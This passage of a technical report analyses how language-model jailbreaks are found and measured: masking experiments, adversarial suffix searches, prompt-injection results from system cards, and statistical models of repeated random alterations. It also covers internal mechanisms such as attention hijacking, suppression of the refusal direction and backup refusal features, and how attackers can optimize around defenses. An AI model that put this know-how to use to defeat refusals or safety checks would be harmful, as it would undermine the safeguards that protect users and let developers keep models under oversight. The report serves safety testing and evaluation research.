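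A fairly simple test would be to compute parity coefficients from the same masked questions. Each coefficient averages all 2ⁿ scores with equal weight, so independent noise affects every order equally. If the high-order coefficients also changed the most from one template to the next, noise amplification could not be the reason. Until someone runs this test, the ranking by order is less secure than the general finding of instability. OR interactions complicate this further because the split between AND and OR is fitted to the scores, so a new template can move an effect from one part to the other and make both look unstable.

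Larger models were more stable. Within the Qwen2.5 series, IPS fell from 1.68 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 1.27 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Instruction-tuned models were generally more stable than their base models, and including a worked example in the prompt also helped. Most of the improvement came from low-order interactions, while high-order ones changed little. The pattern held for open-ended instructions, and when the team paraphrased or reordered the instruction instead of changing its formatting. The strongest current models may be more stable than any of these 50, but increasing size alone did not fix the high-order interactions within the tested range.

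These results don't contradict SPEX. A model could combine only a few words at a time under every template, yet the words or the direction of their combined effect could change with the template. The low order would then be a property of the model, while the particular interactions would depend on the whole prompt. Knowing the order would be of limited help in testing, because a tester who knows that four words matter at a time still has to find out which four, and may have to start again with a new template.

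### A failure that needs 20 words

A more basic weakness of a good average fit is that it can miss the failure itself. Suppose a model's failure on a prompt requires 20 particular words, so that masking any one of them prevents it. A random mask keeps each word with probability one half, so it keeps all 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 masks on average.

| Words the failure needs | Share of random masks that keep them all | Expected number in 10,000 masks |
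|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 313 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.01 |

The 10,000 test masks therefore have about a 1 percent chance of showing the 20-word failure at least once, and the 43,008 masks that SPEX uses for its longest inputs have about a 4 percent chance.

R² barely registers the omission. Let the failure shift the model's score by ten times the score's usual standard deviation, which is an enormous jump, and let a formula predict everything except that jump. Averaged over all masks, the formula loses

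$$1 - R^2 \approx \frac{10^2}{2^{20}} \approx 0.0001$$

so its R² is 0.9999. In the unlikely event that one of the 10,000 test masks does show the failure, the measured R² drops only to about 0.99. Yet the formula gives the wrong answer for the complete prompt, which contains all 20 words. That is the one version in the experiment that somebody might actually send.

In the parity expansion, this failure appears as 2²⁰ terms, each about a millionth of the size of the jump. The terms are perfectly nested, since every subset of the 20 words has its own term, but ProxySPEX's trees still couldn't learn them because almost no training mask would produce the jump. A parity rule over the same 20 words would instead change the score on every mask, so a low-order formula would have a poor R². Random masking is therefore good at ruling out complicated rules that act all the time, but it rarely detects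 a rule that acts only when many words are present together.

Milder masking would help with this example. If each word had a 5 percent chance of being masked instead of 50, about 36 percent of the masks would keep all 20 words. Masking one word at a time would also reveal the rule, because exactly 20 of the single-word deletions would stop the failure. Testers can average over heavily masked prompts or stay close to the original, just as geneticists can use global averages or study the neighborhood of one sequence. Staying close to the original is far more informative when the failure is already known.

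But the tester must already have the failing prompt, because masking only deletes words and cannot add or rearrange them. Once a search has produced an optimized suffix, masking can measure how much the suffix depends on each of its tokens, but it cannot find the suffix by starting from the harmless request. A 20-token prompt has about a million masked versions, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of that length.

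## Prompts found by search or random alteration

Automated search can produce prompts that make a model fail, which researchers can then analyze by masking. Researchers have searched over tokens for strings that make safety-trained models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Early studies measured success rates on models that are now obsolete, so only recent tests show how well leading models resist automated attacks.

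*Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that used 7,826 harmful requests against two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A panel of three judge models rechecked every apparent success. The strongest attack, an adaptive search that uses the target's answers to choose what to try next, succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5 percent of requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked.

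OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of automated attempts, compared with 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate benchmark of 1,810 attacks curated by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

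Astra is clearly harder to break than Sol, but a persistent attacker still sometimes succeeds. These figures don't show how often token search would work, because OpenAI gives no separate rate for unreadable strings. OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker it uses in its tests. In the tests with fixed jailbreak prompts, half came from an attacker not used in training, so results on that half are a better guide to how Astra would handle a new attacker.

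### Each token as a factor

A tester can treat each position in the prompt as a factor and the token in that position as its level. These factors describe the prompt completely, so each cell contains exactly one prompt, and variation within a cell comes only from the model's random sampling. The factors now include the tokens of the gibberish string, so the tester can ask how many of them must be in place for the failure to occur.

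Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, studied this kind of dependence with harmless prompts. They collected 100 answers from the model Vicuna-7B to each of 100 ordinary instructions. For each instruction, they then searched for another prompt that made the same answers as probable as possible. They measured the distance from the original prompt $p^*$ to the new prompt $p$ as

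$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{answer} \mid p^*) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid p)\right]$$

averaged over answers to $p^*$. The distance is zero if both prompts produce every answer with the same probability.

For the instruction "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string made mostly of word fragments, at a distance of 4.4. GPT-4 was asked to guess the prompt from the same 100 answers and suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", at a distance of 16.3. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens did about as well as GPT-4 overall, and those that started from GPT-4's guess improved on it for 92 percent of the instructions.

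By measured distance, the fragments are closer to the original prompt than GPT-4's question is, although a tester who classifies prompts by language, tone and framing would put GPT-4's question near the original and have no category for the fragments. The comparison somewhat favors the search, because the search was minimizing this same distance, which also counts trivial differences in how the answers are worded. Still, it shows that prompts can look completely different to a person and produce similar behavior.

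When Melamed and colleagues removed nearly half of the 32,000 tokens, leaving only common English ones, the search did about as well as before. Adding "contains strange characters" to the list of factors would therefore not solve the problem.

Melamed and colleagues tested whether such a string works because of a few recognizable words, with the rest as filler. They replaced each of the first six tokens, one at a time, with a marker for an unknown token, and did the same with the original instructions. A replacement generally changed the output more in the unreadable prompt than in the original instructions. This was especially clear in Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, where very few tokens of the unreadable prompts could be replaced without any effect. In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) also found that most tokens in adversarial suffixes have a high impact, although a minority are redundant.

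These results suggest that the effect of an optimized string depends on many tokens at once, so a failure caused by such a string would have a high trigger order. They do not show what the effect order is. Suppose that ten particular tokens each add 1 to a model's score for complying, that all other tokens add nothing, and that the model complies when the score reaches 10. Replacing any of the ten prevents the failure, so the trigger order is 10. But the score is a sum of single-token effects, so its effect order is 1.

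To measure interactions, an experimenter would have to replace pairs of tokens and compare the joint effect with the effect of each replacement alone. The result would also depend on the scale. For small changes, Melamed and colleagues' distance grows roughly with the square of the change in the log-probabilities. Two replacements that make the same change to the log-probabilities can therefore produce four times the distance of one, even though their effects on the log-probabilities add up.

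Optimized prompts may also differ from ordinary ones simply because they contain less filler. Natural language is very redundant, and a model can probably do without "the" in "Describe the star formation process". A search that optimizes every position tends to leave fewer unnecessary words, so its results could be sensitive to nearly every token without involving more interactions than an ordinary sentence does.

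Melamed and colleagues also shuffled the tokens. In the Pythia models, this changed the output less for the unreadable prompts than for the originals in almost every case. In Mistral-7B, it changed the output more for the unreadable prompt about three quarters of the time. For some models, it may therefore make more sense to describe an optimized string by which tokens it contains than by their positions. If ten different tokens caused a failure in any order, there would be one failing combination of tokens but 3,628,800 failing combinations of tokens and positions. The trigger order would be 10 either way, so it would not measure how common the failure was.

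### What a successful search implies about order

A high trigger order can protect a model against random strings. If a failure needs 20 particular tokens in 20 positions and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random string has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of causing it. But searches do find effective strings, so either many different strings must work or something must guide the search toward the few that do.

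Suppose that an attack needs 20 correct tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and that each correct token raises the model's score for complying by the same amount. A search could then try every token in one position, keep the best and move on to the next, which would take at most two million tries. If the score instead stayed flat until all 20 tokens were correct, the search would do no better than guessing because it would have no sign of progress.

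Rare strings that a search can find therefore probably have a high trigger order but also substantial low-order effects on the score. A tester who records only whether the model complied will miss those effects. In a milder example, Duan, Lin and Yang's experiment with altered images and questions, each change alone left the answer correct but lowered its margin. Adding up these losses predicted most of the failures when the changes were combined.

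The searches for harmless prompts hint that token effects aren't purely additive. If they were, the best token for each position wouldn't depend on the other tokens, and a completed search would reach the same result from any starting point. But for 90 percent of the instructions, searches that started from GPT-4's guess did better than those that started from arbitrary tokens. Interactions could explain this, because a search that changes one token at a time can get stuck when two tokens need to change together. The evidence is weak, though, because the searches from arbitrary tokens may just have stopped too early.

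### Pairs of pixels in large contexts

Tiny changes to a photograph's pixels can make an image classifier misidentify it. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that such changes mainly affected high-order interactions between pixels and left low-order ones largely intact.

Ren and colleagues' result isn't direct evidence that adversarial inputs exploit high-order interactions in this report's sense, because they define "order" differently. They always measure the interaction between two pixels, i and j. With a set S of other pixels visible and the rest masked, the interaction is the effect on the classifier's score of revealing both i and j, minus the sum of the effects of revealing each one alone. They average this over all sets S of size m and call m the order. A "high-order interaction" is therefore an interaction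 between two pixels when many others are visible, and not necessarily an interaction among many pixels.

The product expansion, with masked pixels as its baseline, shows how the two meanings are related. A term involving only i and j contributes equally to the measured interaction at every m. A three-way term with one further pixel contributes only when S includes that pixel. In an image with 102 pixels, it therefore contributes for 10 percent of the sets when m is 10 and for 90 percent when m is 90. For a five-way term, the share rises from 0.07 percent to about 73 percent.

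If an attack mainly changes the interactions at large m, pair terms can't fully explain the change, because altering them would affect small m equally. Three-way terms could be enough, so the result supports an effect order above 2 but doesn't establish how far above.

The masking itself may also explain part of the pattern. At small m, masking hides most of the image, including most of the pixels the attack altered. An attack that relies on many tiny changes would then have little effect on the measured interactions, whatever the classifier had learned.

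Ren and colleagues tested image classifiers, and their finding may not hold for language models. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, whereas a suffix adds tokens and leaves the words of the request unchanged. A comparable experiment would measure interactions between pairs of words in the request, with and without the suffix, while varying how many other words were visible. In a related template experiment by Qin, Wang and colleagues, interactions among many words were the least stable, but the changes were harmless and "order" had its usual meaning, the number of words that interact.

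### Random alterations of the same prompt

Another way to get past a refusal is to alter the prompt at random many times, independently, and see whether any version works. The altered prompts keep the same language, tone and framing, so they all belong to one cell. Because each alteration comes from a known random process, a tester can also estimate how often failures occur.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proposes a statistical model of this process. The probability that prompt b with alteration a produces an unsafe answer is

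$$p_{b,a} = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the sampling temperature, which controls how often the language model picks less probable tokens. Each prompt has a barrier $\alpha_b$ that stays the same for every alteration. Each alteration also has an extra barrier $\eta_{b,a}$, drawn at random from an exponential distribution with rate $\beta_b$. A small $\beta_b$ means alterations of the same prompt differ greatly in how well they work.

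If a tester makes N alterations and samples M answers to each, the probability that none of the answers is unsafe is

$$\left[\left\langle (1 - p_{b,a})^M \right\rangle_a\right]^N$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over alterations. Biroli fitted the model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using harmful requests from AdvBench. Five numbers for each language model describe how $\alpha_b$ and $\beta_b$ vary between prompts.

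The fitted values show how much within-cell variation can differ between two language models. The table applies Biroli's formula at temperature 1 to a prompt with average values of $\alpha_b$ and $\log \beta_b$. A "failure" is an answer that an automated judge would flag as unsafe.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for the median alteration (%) | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| Average failure rate over all alterations (%) | 7.6 | 4.9 |
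| Chance of any failure in 100 answers to one altered prompt (%) | 47 | 97 |
| Chance of any failure in one answer to each of 100 altered prompts (%) | more than 99.9 | 99 |

Which alteration the tester uses hardly matters for Gemma, but for Llama most alterations almost never work and a minority work often. A tester who reruns one altered Llama prompt 100 times has about an even chance of seeing no failure, while trying 100 different alterations would almost certainly produce at least one. Biroli adjusted the strength of the alterations separately for each model to keep failure rates in a similar range, so the table does not show which model is safer.

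Prompts also differ in how often they fail, which changes how failures accumulate over a test set. Suppose half of the prompts fail on 10 percent of attempts and the other half on 0.1 percent, for an average of about 5 percent. If every prompt failed at the average rate, more than 99 percent of them would fail at least once in 100 attempts. With the mixed rates, only about 55 percent would, because nearly all of the vulnerable prompts but only about 10 percent of the resistant ones would fail at least once.

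Biroli's model allows for such differences, and its predictions remain accurate well beyond the data used to fit it. For two Qwen models, Biroli fitted it to at most 100 alterations per prompt and predicted the share of prompts that would survive up to 10,000. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for an earlier statistical model.

The curve also depends on how many prompts the tester includes. Once all but the hardest prompt have failed, the survival rate depends on that prompt alone and falls much faster. When Biroli repeated the analysis with random subsets of the prompts, this drop came later for larger subsets. Biroli argues that a similar drop reported in earlier work may come from the size of the test set rather than the language models.

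The absolute failure rates are less reliable than the shape of the curve. In a human audit of one Qwen model, only 14 percent of the answers that the main judge flagged were actually harmful, compared with 79 percent for a stricter judge. Biroli's predictions were about as accurate with the stricter labels, although up to 43 of the 400 prompts then never failed. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do, but the same structure appeared when Biroli altered characters instead.

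### How the number of attempts changes the order

Allowing repeated attempts can lower the trigger order. The chatbot described earlier fails on 1 percent of neutral, direct requests in English, and Welsh, urgency and the story framing each add 5 percentage points. With a limit of 15 percent on the chance of failure in a single attempt, its trigger order was 3. If the same limit applies to the chance of at least one failure in ten independent attempts, the order is 1, because one setting raises the chance to 6 percent per attempt and 46 percent over ten. With 20 attempts, even a neutral, direct request in English has an 18 percent chance of at least one failure, so no special setting is needed.

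A trigger order for a language model therefore needs a stated number of attempts as well as a limit on the failure rate. Success rates in security tests also need a stated number of attempts. Gray Swan reported a success rate of 8.5 percent within 15 attempts for Astra. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, that would correspond to about 0.6 percent per attempt. If the model instead failed every time in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the success rate would be 8.5 percent on the first attempt. The two cases call for different responses, because in the second a developer could concentrate on the few vulnerable scenarios.

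### Search success and failure frequency

Biroli's formula does not apply to searches that learn from earlier attempts, as Biroli points out. The formula raises the probability of surviving one alteration to the power N, which is valid only if the alterations are independent draws from the same distribution. In an adaptive search, each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, so the hundredth attempt can be far more likely to succeed than the first.

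For the same reason, the success rate of a search measures how easily the search can reach a failure within its budget, not how common failures are. Suppose one chatbot fails on one suffix in a billion and another on one in 10³⁰, but for both the score rises steadily as the search gets closer to a failing suffix. A search might break both within an hour and record a 100 percent success rate for each, even though failures are 10²¹ times as common in the first.

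Statisticians can often correct for uneven sampling. A pollster who interviews too many retired people can give each of them less weight, because the pollster knows roughly how likely each group was to be interviewed. But the probability that an adaptive search tries a particular string is usually unknown, and for most strings it is practically zero. Reweighting cannot recover information about strings the search had no chance of trying.

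TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly warns that the 3.77 percent success rate of indirect attacks against Sol in OpenAI's test environments is not the probability of a breach in real use. That probability also depends on how often anyone attacks and how well the attacker searches.

Estimating frequency from random samples has the opposite weakness. If a tester draws a million 20-token suffixes at random and none causes a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about three in a million. This is a strong result for randomly drawn suffixes, but an attacker needs only one that works, and up to about 3 × 10⁹⁴ of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes could still cause failures.

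Collecting ten times as many samples lowers the limit only tenfold. A sample of real user prompts has the same problem. It can give a good estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, but that estimate no longer applies once someone chooses prompts because they cause failures.

After a search has found a failing string, testers can still use random sampling by altering the string at random, in a way they specify beforehand, and counting how many altered versions also fail. This gives a valid failure rate for strings near the original. If most of the altered versions fail, blocking only the exact string will do little good. If almost none do, the failure is confined to a small region around that string, though other failing strings may exist elsewhere.

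## Measurements inside the model

An optimized string can need nearly all of its tokens to work and still have a simple effect on the model. If ten particular tokens cause a failure by pushing one internal quantity past a limit, using that quantity as a factor lowers the trigger order to 1, as the mismatch factor did for the two languages. Internal factors are the best answer to the doubts raised so far, because even undiscovered strings must act through the model's internal state, so a tester with the right factors would not have to guess the string.

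A model's internal state consists of activations, which are long lists of numbers that the model computes at every token position in each layer. With open models, researchers can read these numbers and change them while the model runs.

### Attention just before the answer

Attention lets one position in a text take in information from earlier positions. In the chat template, a few fixed tokens separate the user's message from the model's answer. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that optimized suffixes work mainly through the positions of these tokens.

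GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a standard automated search, produced 1,200 suffixes for the small model Gemma2-2B. The search fitted each suffix to a single harmful instruction, but most suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of the instructions tested, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent. A suffix's universality is the share of tested instructions it works on.

In 1,000 successful attacks, the team blocked attention from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time. The attacks consistently failed when the blocked group was the template tokens, but only occasionally when it was another group. The team also took 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same instruction and copied the attention outputs at the template positions from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

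The attention output at a position is a sum of contributions from the tokens before it. If $Y$ is the total at the last template position and $Y_{\text{suffix}}$ is the suffix's part, the suffix's dominance is

$$\frac{\langle Y_{\text{suffix}}, Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

and the values for all tokens add up to 1. Across 350 suffixes, average dominance in layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with universality. The relationship persisted among attempts that the model refused, so high dominance is not just a by-product of success. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30 percent of the variance in rank, which leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained.

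Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the finding to build a defense, weakening the strongest 1 percent of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their strength. On prompts where the attack had succeeded about 60 percent of the time, its success rate fell to 9 percent for Gemma2, 16 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 points. The lower success rates support the causal explanation, especially because the defense worked without identifying which tokens were the suffix.

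However, the attacker had not prepared for this defense. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a similar result for another defense, which strengthens the refusal signal when a detector fires. That defense cut the success rate of GCG suffixes against Mistral-7B from 41 to 18 percent. But the added signal is a differentiable function of the activations, so an attacker with access to the model can include the defense when searching for a suffix.

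Attention explains less of another attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), blocking early attention to those words raised the refusal rate from 3 to 24 percent, compared with 1 percent in a matched control, but most of the attacks still worked.

### Predicting which suffixes transfer

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, October 2025) comes closer to measuring an interaction order inside the model. It examines when a suffix made for one request works on another.

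They used a "refusal direction" that Andy Arditi and colleagues had introduced in 2024. It is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. Let $v$ be this direction, $a$ the activation at the end of a request, and $a'$ the activation after adding a suffix. The study's three predictors are:

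- refusal connectivity, $c = a \cdot v$, which measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction;
- suffix push, $p = a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$, which measures how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal;
- orthogonal shift, $o$, which measures how far the suffix moves it in all other directions.

The team made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99, which gave 990,000 pairs for each of four models. They then fitted

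$$\text{log-odds of success} = \beta_0 + \beta_c c + \beta_p p + \beta_o o + \beta_{cp}cp + \beta_{co}co + \beta_{po}po + u$$

where $u$ stands for random adjustments for the request, the suffix and the request the suffix was made for. They rescaled each predictor to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
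| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Connectivity × push | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.09 | −0.19 |
| Connectivity × shift | 0.69 | −0.25 | −0.29 | 0.01 |
| Push × shift | −0.91 | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Variance explained by the terms above (%) | 69 | 50 | 59 | 19 |
| Variance explained with random adjustments (%) | 84 | 87 | 83 | 66 |

Suffix push has a large effect. For a pair with average values in Qwen, raising the push by one standard deviation increases the chance of success from about 3 percent to 39 percent. By comparison, the similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 5 percent of the variance in any model.

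Ball and colleagues describe the interactions as small relative to the main effects, which is true for suffix push but not always for orthogonal shift. In Qwen, the interaction of push and shift (−0.91) is three times the size of the main effect of shift (0.29). With average connectivity, one extra standard deviation of shift raises the log-odds by 1.20 when push is one standard deviation below average, and lowers them by 0.62 when push is one standard deviation above. A model without the pair term could not represent this reversal. The regression has no three-way term, so it can't rule out a three-way interaction.

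These interactions also depend on the choice of factors. Ball and colleagues could have used the final projection, $F = a' \cdot v$, instead of the push. In the original units, $p = c - F$, so the product $cp$ becomes $c^2 - cF$. The predictions are identical, but part of the interaction between $c$ and $p$ is now a quadratic term in $c$ alone.

An internal factor can also look simple because it is close to the model's answer. Arditi and colleagues observed that the probability of a reply beginning with "I" closely tracks refusal, since refusals often begin with phrases such as "I'm sorry". Using that probability as a factor would be nearly as circular as using "belongs to the failure set". The refusal direction is less circular because it comes from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, but researchers still measure it just before the answer, in whichever layer gives the most control over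 refusal.

For Llama-3.2, the three measurements and their interactions explain only 19 percent of the variance. If a tester sorted prompts into cells using these measurements, outcomes within a cell would still vary a great deal.

### Attacks with different internal effects

*HARC* (2026) compares three kinds of attack using two directions, one for recognizing harm and one for refusing, and finds a different pattern for each kind of attack while the model reads the prompt. So one internal factor may not be enough, though it might be if every jailbreak suppressed the refusal direction.

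| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a role-play persona | present | suppressed |
| PAIR, repeated rewriting by another language model | suppressed | present |
| CodeAttack, a request disguised as a coding task | suppressed | suppressed |

If these signals were either on or off and the model refused only when both were on, an attack could succeed by suppressing either one. The trigger order would be 1 and the effect order 2, as for the chatbot that failed on any Welsh or urgent request. But successful CodeAttack prompts and harmless prompts both lack these signals, so the two factors can't tell them apart. The number of factors also depends on which layer the researcher measures, because the harm and refusal directions merge into one in some layers.

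Training can also change the internal order. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model several refusal directions, so that if an attack suppresses one, the others can still produce a refusal. If each of k directions were enough to produce a refusal by itself, an attack would have to suppress all k. The failure would then have trigger order k, and in this case a higher order would be a sign of a better defense.

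### Features that matter while inactive

Sparse autoencoders give researchers a much longer list of internal factors. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. Some features correspond to recognizable ideas, such as violence or legal language.

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) looked for features that cause refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team started with features close to the refusal direction and narrowed them down to smaller sets whose removal made the model comply. For Llama, this left 110 features across all prompts, and removing the relevant ones produced harmful answers to about 70 percent of 861 harmful prompts. As a control, the team removed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features, which never made Llama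 comply.

77 of the 110 features were inactive on prompts where they seemed to matter. When the team removed only the active features, the number of harmful answers fell to 372, or 43 percent of the prompts. Gemma showed the same pattern, falling from 33 to 12 percent. To explain this, Prakash and colleagues propose that some inactive features are backups, which switch on when the active ones are removed.

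Suppose feature A produces refusal and feature B takes over if A is missing. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other still produces refusal. The model complies only when both are removed, so the failure is a pair interaction with no single-factor effects. A tester who removed one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Strong interactions of this kind are compatible with the weaker ones in Ball and colleagues' regression. Suffix push adds up the effects of many features, so the total can stay the same when a backup replaces a lost feature. Ball and colleagues also compared activations from real prompts, while Prakash and colleagues removed features by hand.

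Prakash and colleagues also fitted pairwise interactions directly, using a factorization machine:

$$\hat y = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle \mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j \rangle x_i x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. Each feature has a short vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, and the dot product of two features' vectors gives the coefficient for their interaction. With vectors of length 20, the pairwise interactions among a thousand features require 20,000 numbers instead of 499,500 separate coefficients.

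The factorization machine is weaker evidence about refusal than the removal experiments, because the team trained it to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, not to predict whether the language model would refuse. They used it to find further features, and removing those led to harmful answers far more often than removing features chosen by a linear model, which has no interaction terms. They conclude that the features interact nonlinearly. But they chose the factorization machine's features for their similarity to ones already known to cause refusal, and the linear model's features for the size of their weights. This difference in selection could explain much of the difference in results.

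Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied the same two models in a companion paper, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, and found that features for harm activate separate features for refusal. Suppressing Gemma's harm features reduced the activity of its refusal features by 50 percent, and adding a readable suffix with words such as "fictional" reduced it by 72 percent. The more a suffix had already reduced this activity, the less suppressing the harm features reduced it further. This is an interaction, but some interaction was inevitable because the two separate reductions add up to 122 percent and activity can't fall by more than 100 percent.

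A list of factors made from sparse-autoencoder features is also unstable. Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 30 percent of features recurred when researchers retrained an autoencoder from a different random start. People cannot reliably name the features either. When they judged which kinds of harm a feature represented, their labels matched the model's activations only 13 percent of the time.

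### Covering neurons instead of prompts

Software engineers used internal states as test factors before language models became common. Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extended it to t-way coverage with a tool called DeepCT. Each neuron is a factor with two levels, on and off, and a pair of neurons is fully covered once the tests have produced all four combinations.

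Ma and colleagues tried this on two small networks that recognize handwritten digits. They first made 10,000 random alterations of each of 1,000 images and set aside the 266 images for which at least one network made a mistake. They then ran DeepCT on 50 of the remaining images, and for all 50 it found alterations that fooled each network. DeepCT did much better than random testing on these images, but it also used a solver to calculate small changes that would produce a chosen neuron state. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of covering pairs from the benefit of the solver.

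The number of combinations is a serious problem for larger models. A layer with 4,096 neurons has about 34 million on-off combinations of two neurons and 92 billion combinations of three. Later studies have mostly used simpler criteria.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, measured coverage in four language models, starting with 1,500 ordinary queries. Adding 500 paraphrases raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by an average of 3 percent, while 500 attack prompts raised it by 15 percent. Their classifier, trained on the number of active neurons in each part of a model, distinguished attack prompts from normal ones with an average accuracy of 93.6 percent across three models.

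The classifier's training data included no GCG prompts, but it caught 77 to 89 percent of them, depending on the model. It also wrongly flagged 5 to 18 percent of ordinary questions from a benchmark that was not in its training data. Two of the three models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no safety training, so they had few safeguards for an attack to defeat. The classifier's accuracy on those models suggests that it mainly detects unusual prompts, whether or not they cause a failure.

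A coverage claim needs different evidence, namely that few failing prompts remain once a set of tests has covered the activations and passed. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and one of their results gives reason for doubt. They tried a rule that discards prompts adding less coverage than an average paraphrase, on the assumption that such prompts are redundant. The rule would have discarded 2 percent of attack prompts for Llama-2, 5 percent for Pythia and 22 percent for OPT. These prompts may not all have caused failures, but a tester following the rule would have discarded them without checking.

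*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Ren and colleagues who studied pixels) compared altered inputs that made language models err with altered inputs that did not. The inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than the inputs that did not, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new. Coverage was a better guide to the variety of a test set than to errors, and it tracked variety in most of the configurations tested.

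In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid counting irrelevant neurons by using a few directions related to safety. They run the model on a small set of harmful prompts, extract the main directions in which the activations vary, and measure how far each test moves the activations along them. Some of their criteria cover single directions and others cover combinations. RACC is the closest current counterpart to t-way coverage with internal factors.

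Varied jailbreak prompts raise the RACC score, while paraphrases and harmless questions raise it very little. Wei and colleagues designed it to do that, so the result confirms that the design works but doesn't show that a fully covered model is safe. Since RACC's directions come from known harmful prompts, a failure that works through some other direction might not raise the score.

### Factors that testers find late and cannot set

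Researchers usually identify internal factors by studying failures they already know about. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the important attention route by analyzing successful attacks, and Prakash and colleagues selected features because removing them made the model comply. The refusal direction is a partial exception, since researchers can compute it before anyone has built an attack. But it is only useful for cases where the model fails to refuse, and a tester looking for an unfamiliar kind of failure doesn't know which direction to measure.

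Testers also can't set internal factors independently, because they choose only the prompt and the model computes the activations from it. For example, Ball and colleagues could not specify a suffix with a strong push and no orthogonal shift. They had to run the search, then measure the push and shift of the suffixes it produced.

The largest layers of DeepCT's smaller network have 64 neurons. If a tester could switch neurons on and off at will, ten tests would cover every pair in every layer. DeepCT instead generated an average of 8,032 tests per image and still fully covered only 94 percent of the pairs. A coverage score doesn't show whether a missing combination is impossible for any image close to the original or just hard to find.

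With an open model, testers can edit the activations directly instead of searching for strings that change them. If the model still refuses after they suppress a refusal direction, that is evidence that any string that works only by suppressing that direction would also fail, including strings nobody has found. But real strings also change other activations, which may matter. If the model fails under editing, the result is also hard to interpret, because there may be no prompt that puts the model in the edited state.

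## Whether different models share the same failures

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot twice on the same text and examples of refusals, changing only the random choices made during training. If the first copy fails on urgent requests in Welsh because the training data contained too few of them, the second should fail on them too. More generally, if the factors on a tester's list, such as language and urgency, explain which prompts fail, and the training data determines which combinations of factors are weak, then models trained alike should fail on mostly the same prompts. If they don't, either each copy has its own weak combinations or the failures depend on details that aren't on the list.

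### One recipe, trained several times

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) reported this experiment for 150 models with a billion parameters each. Developers train such models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

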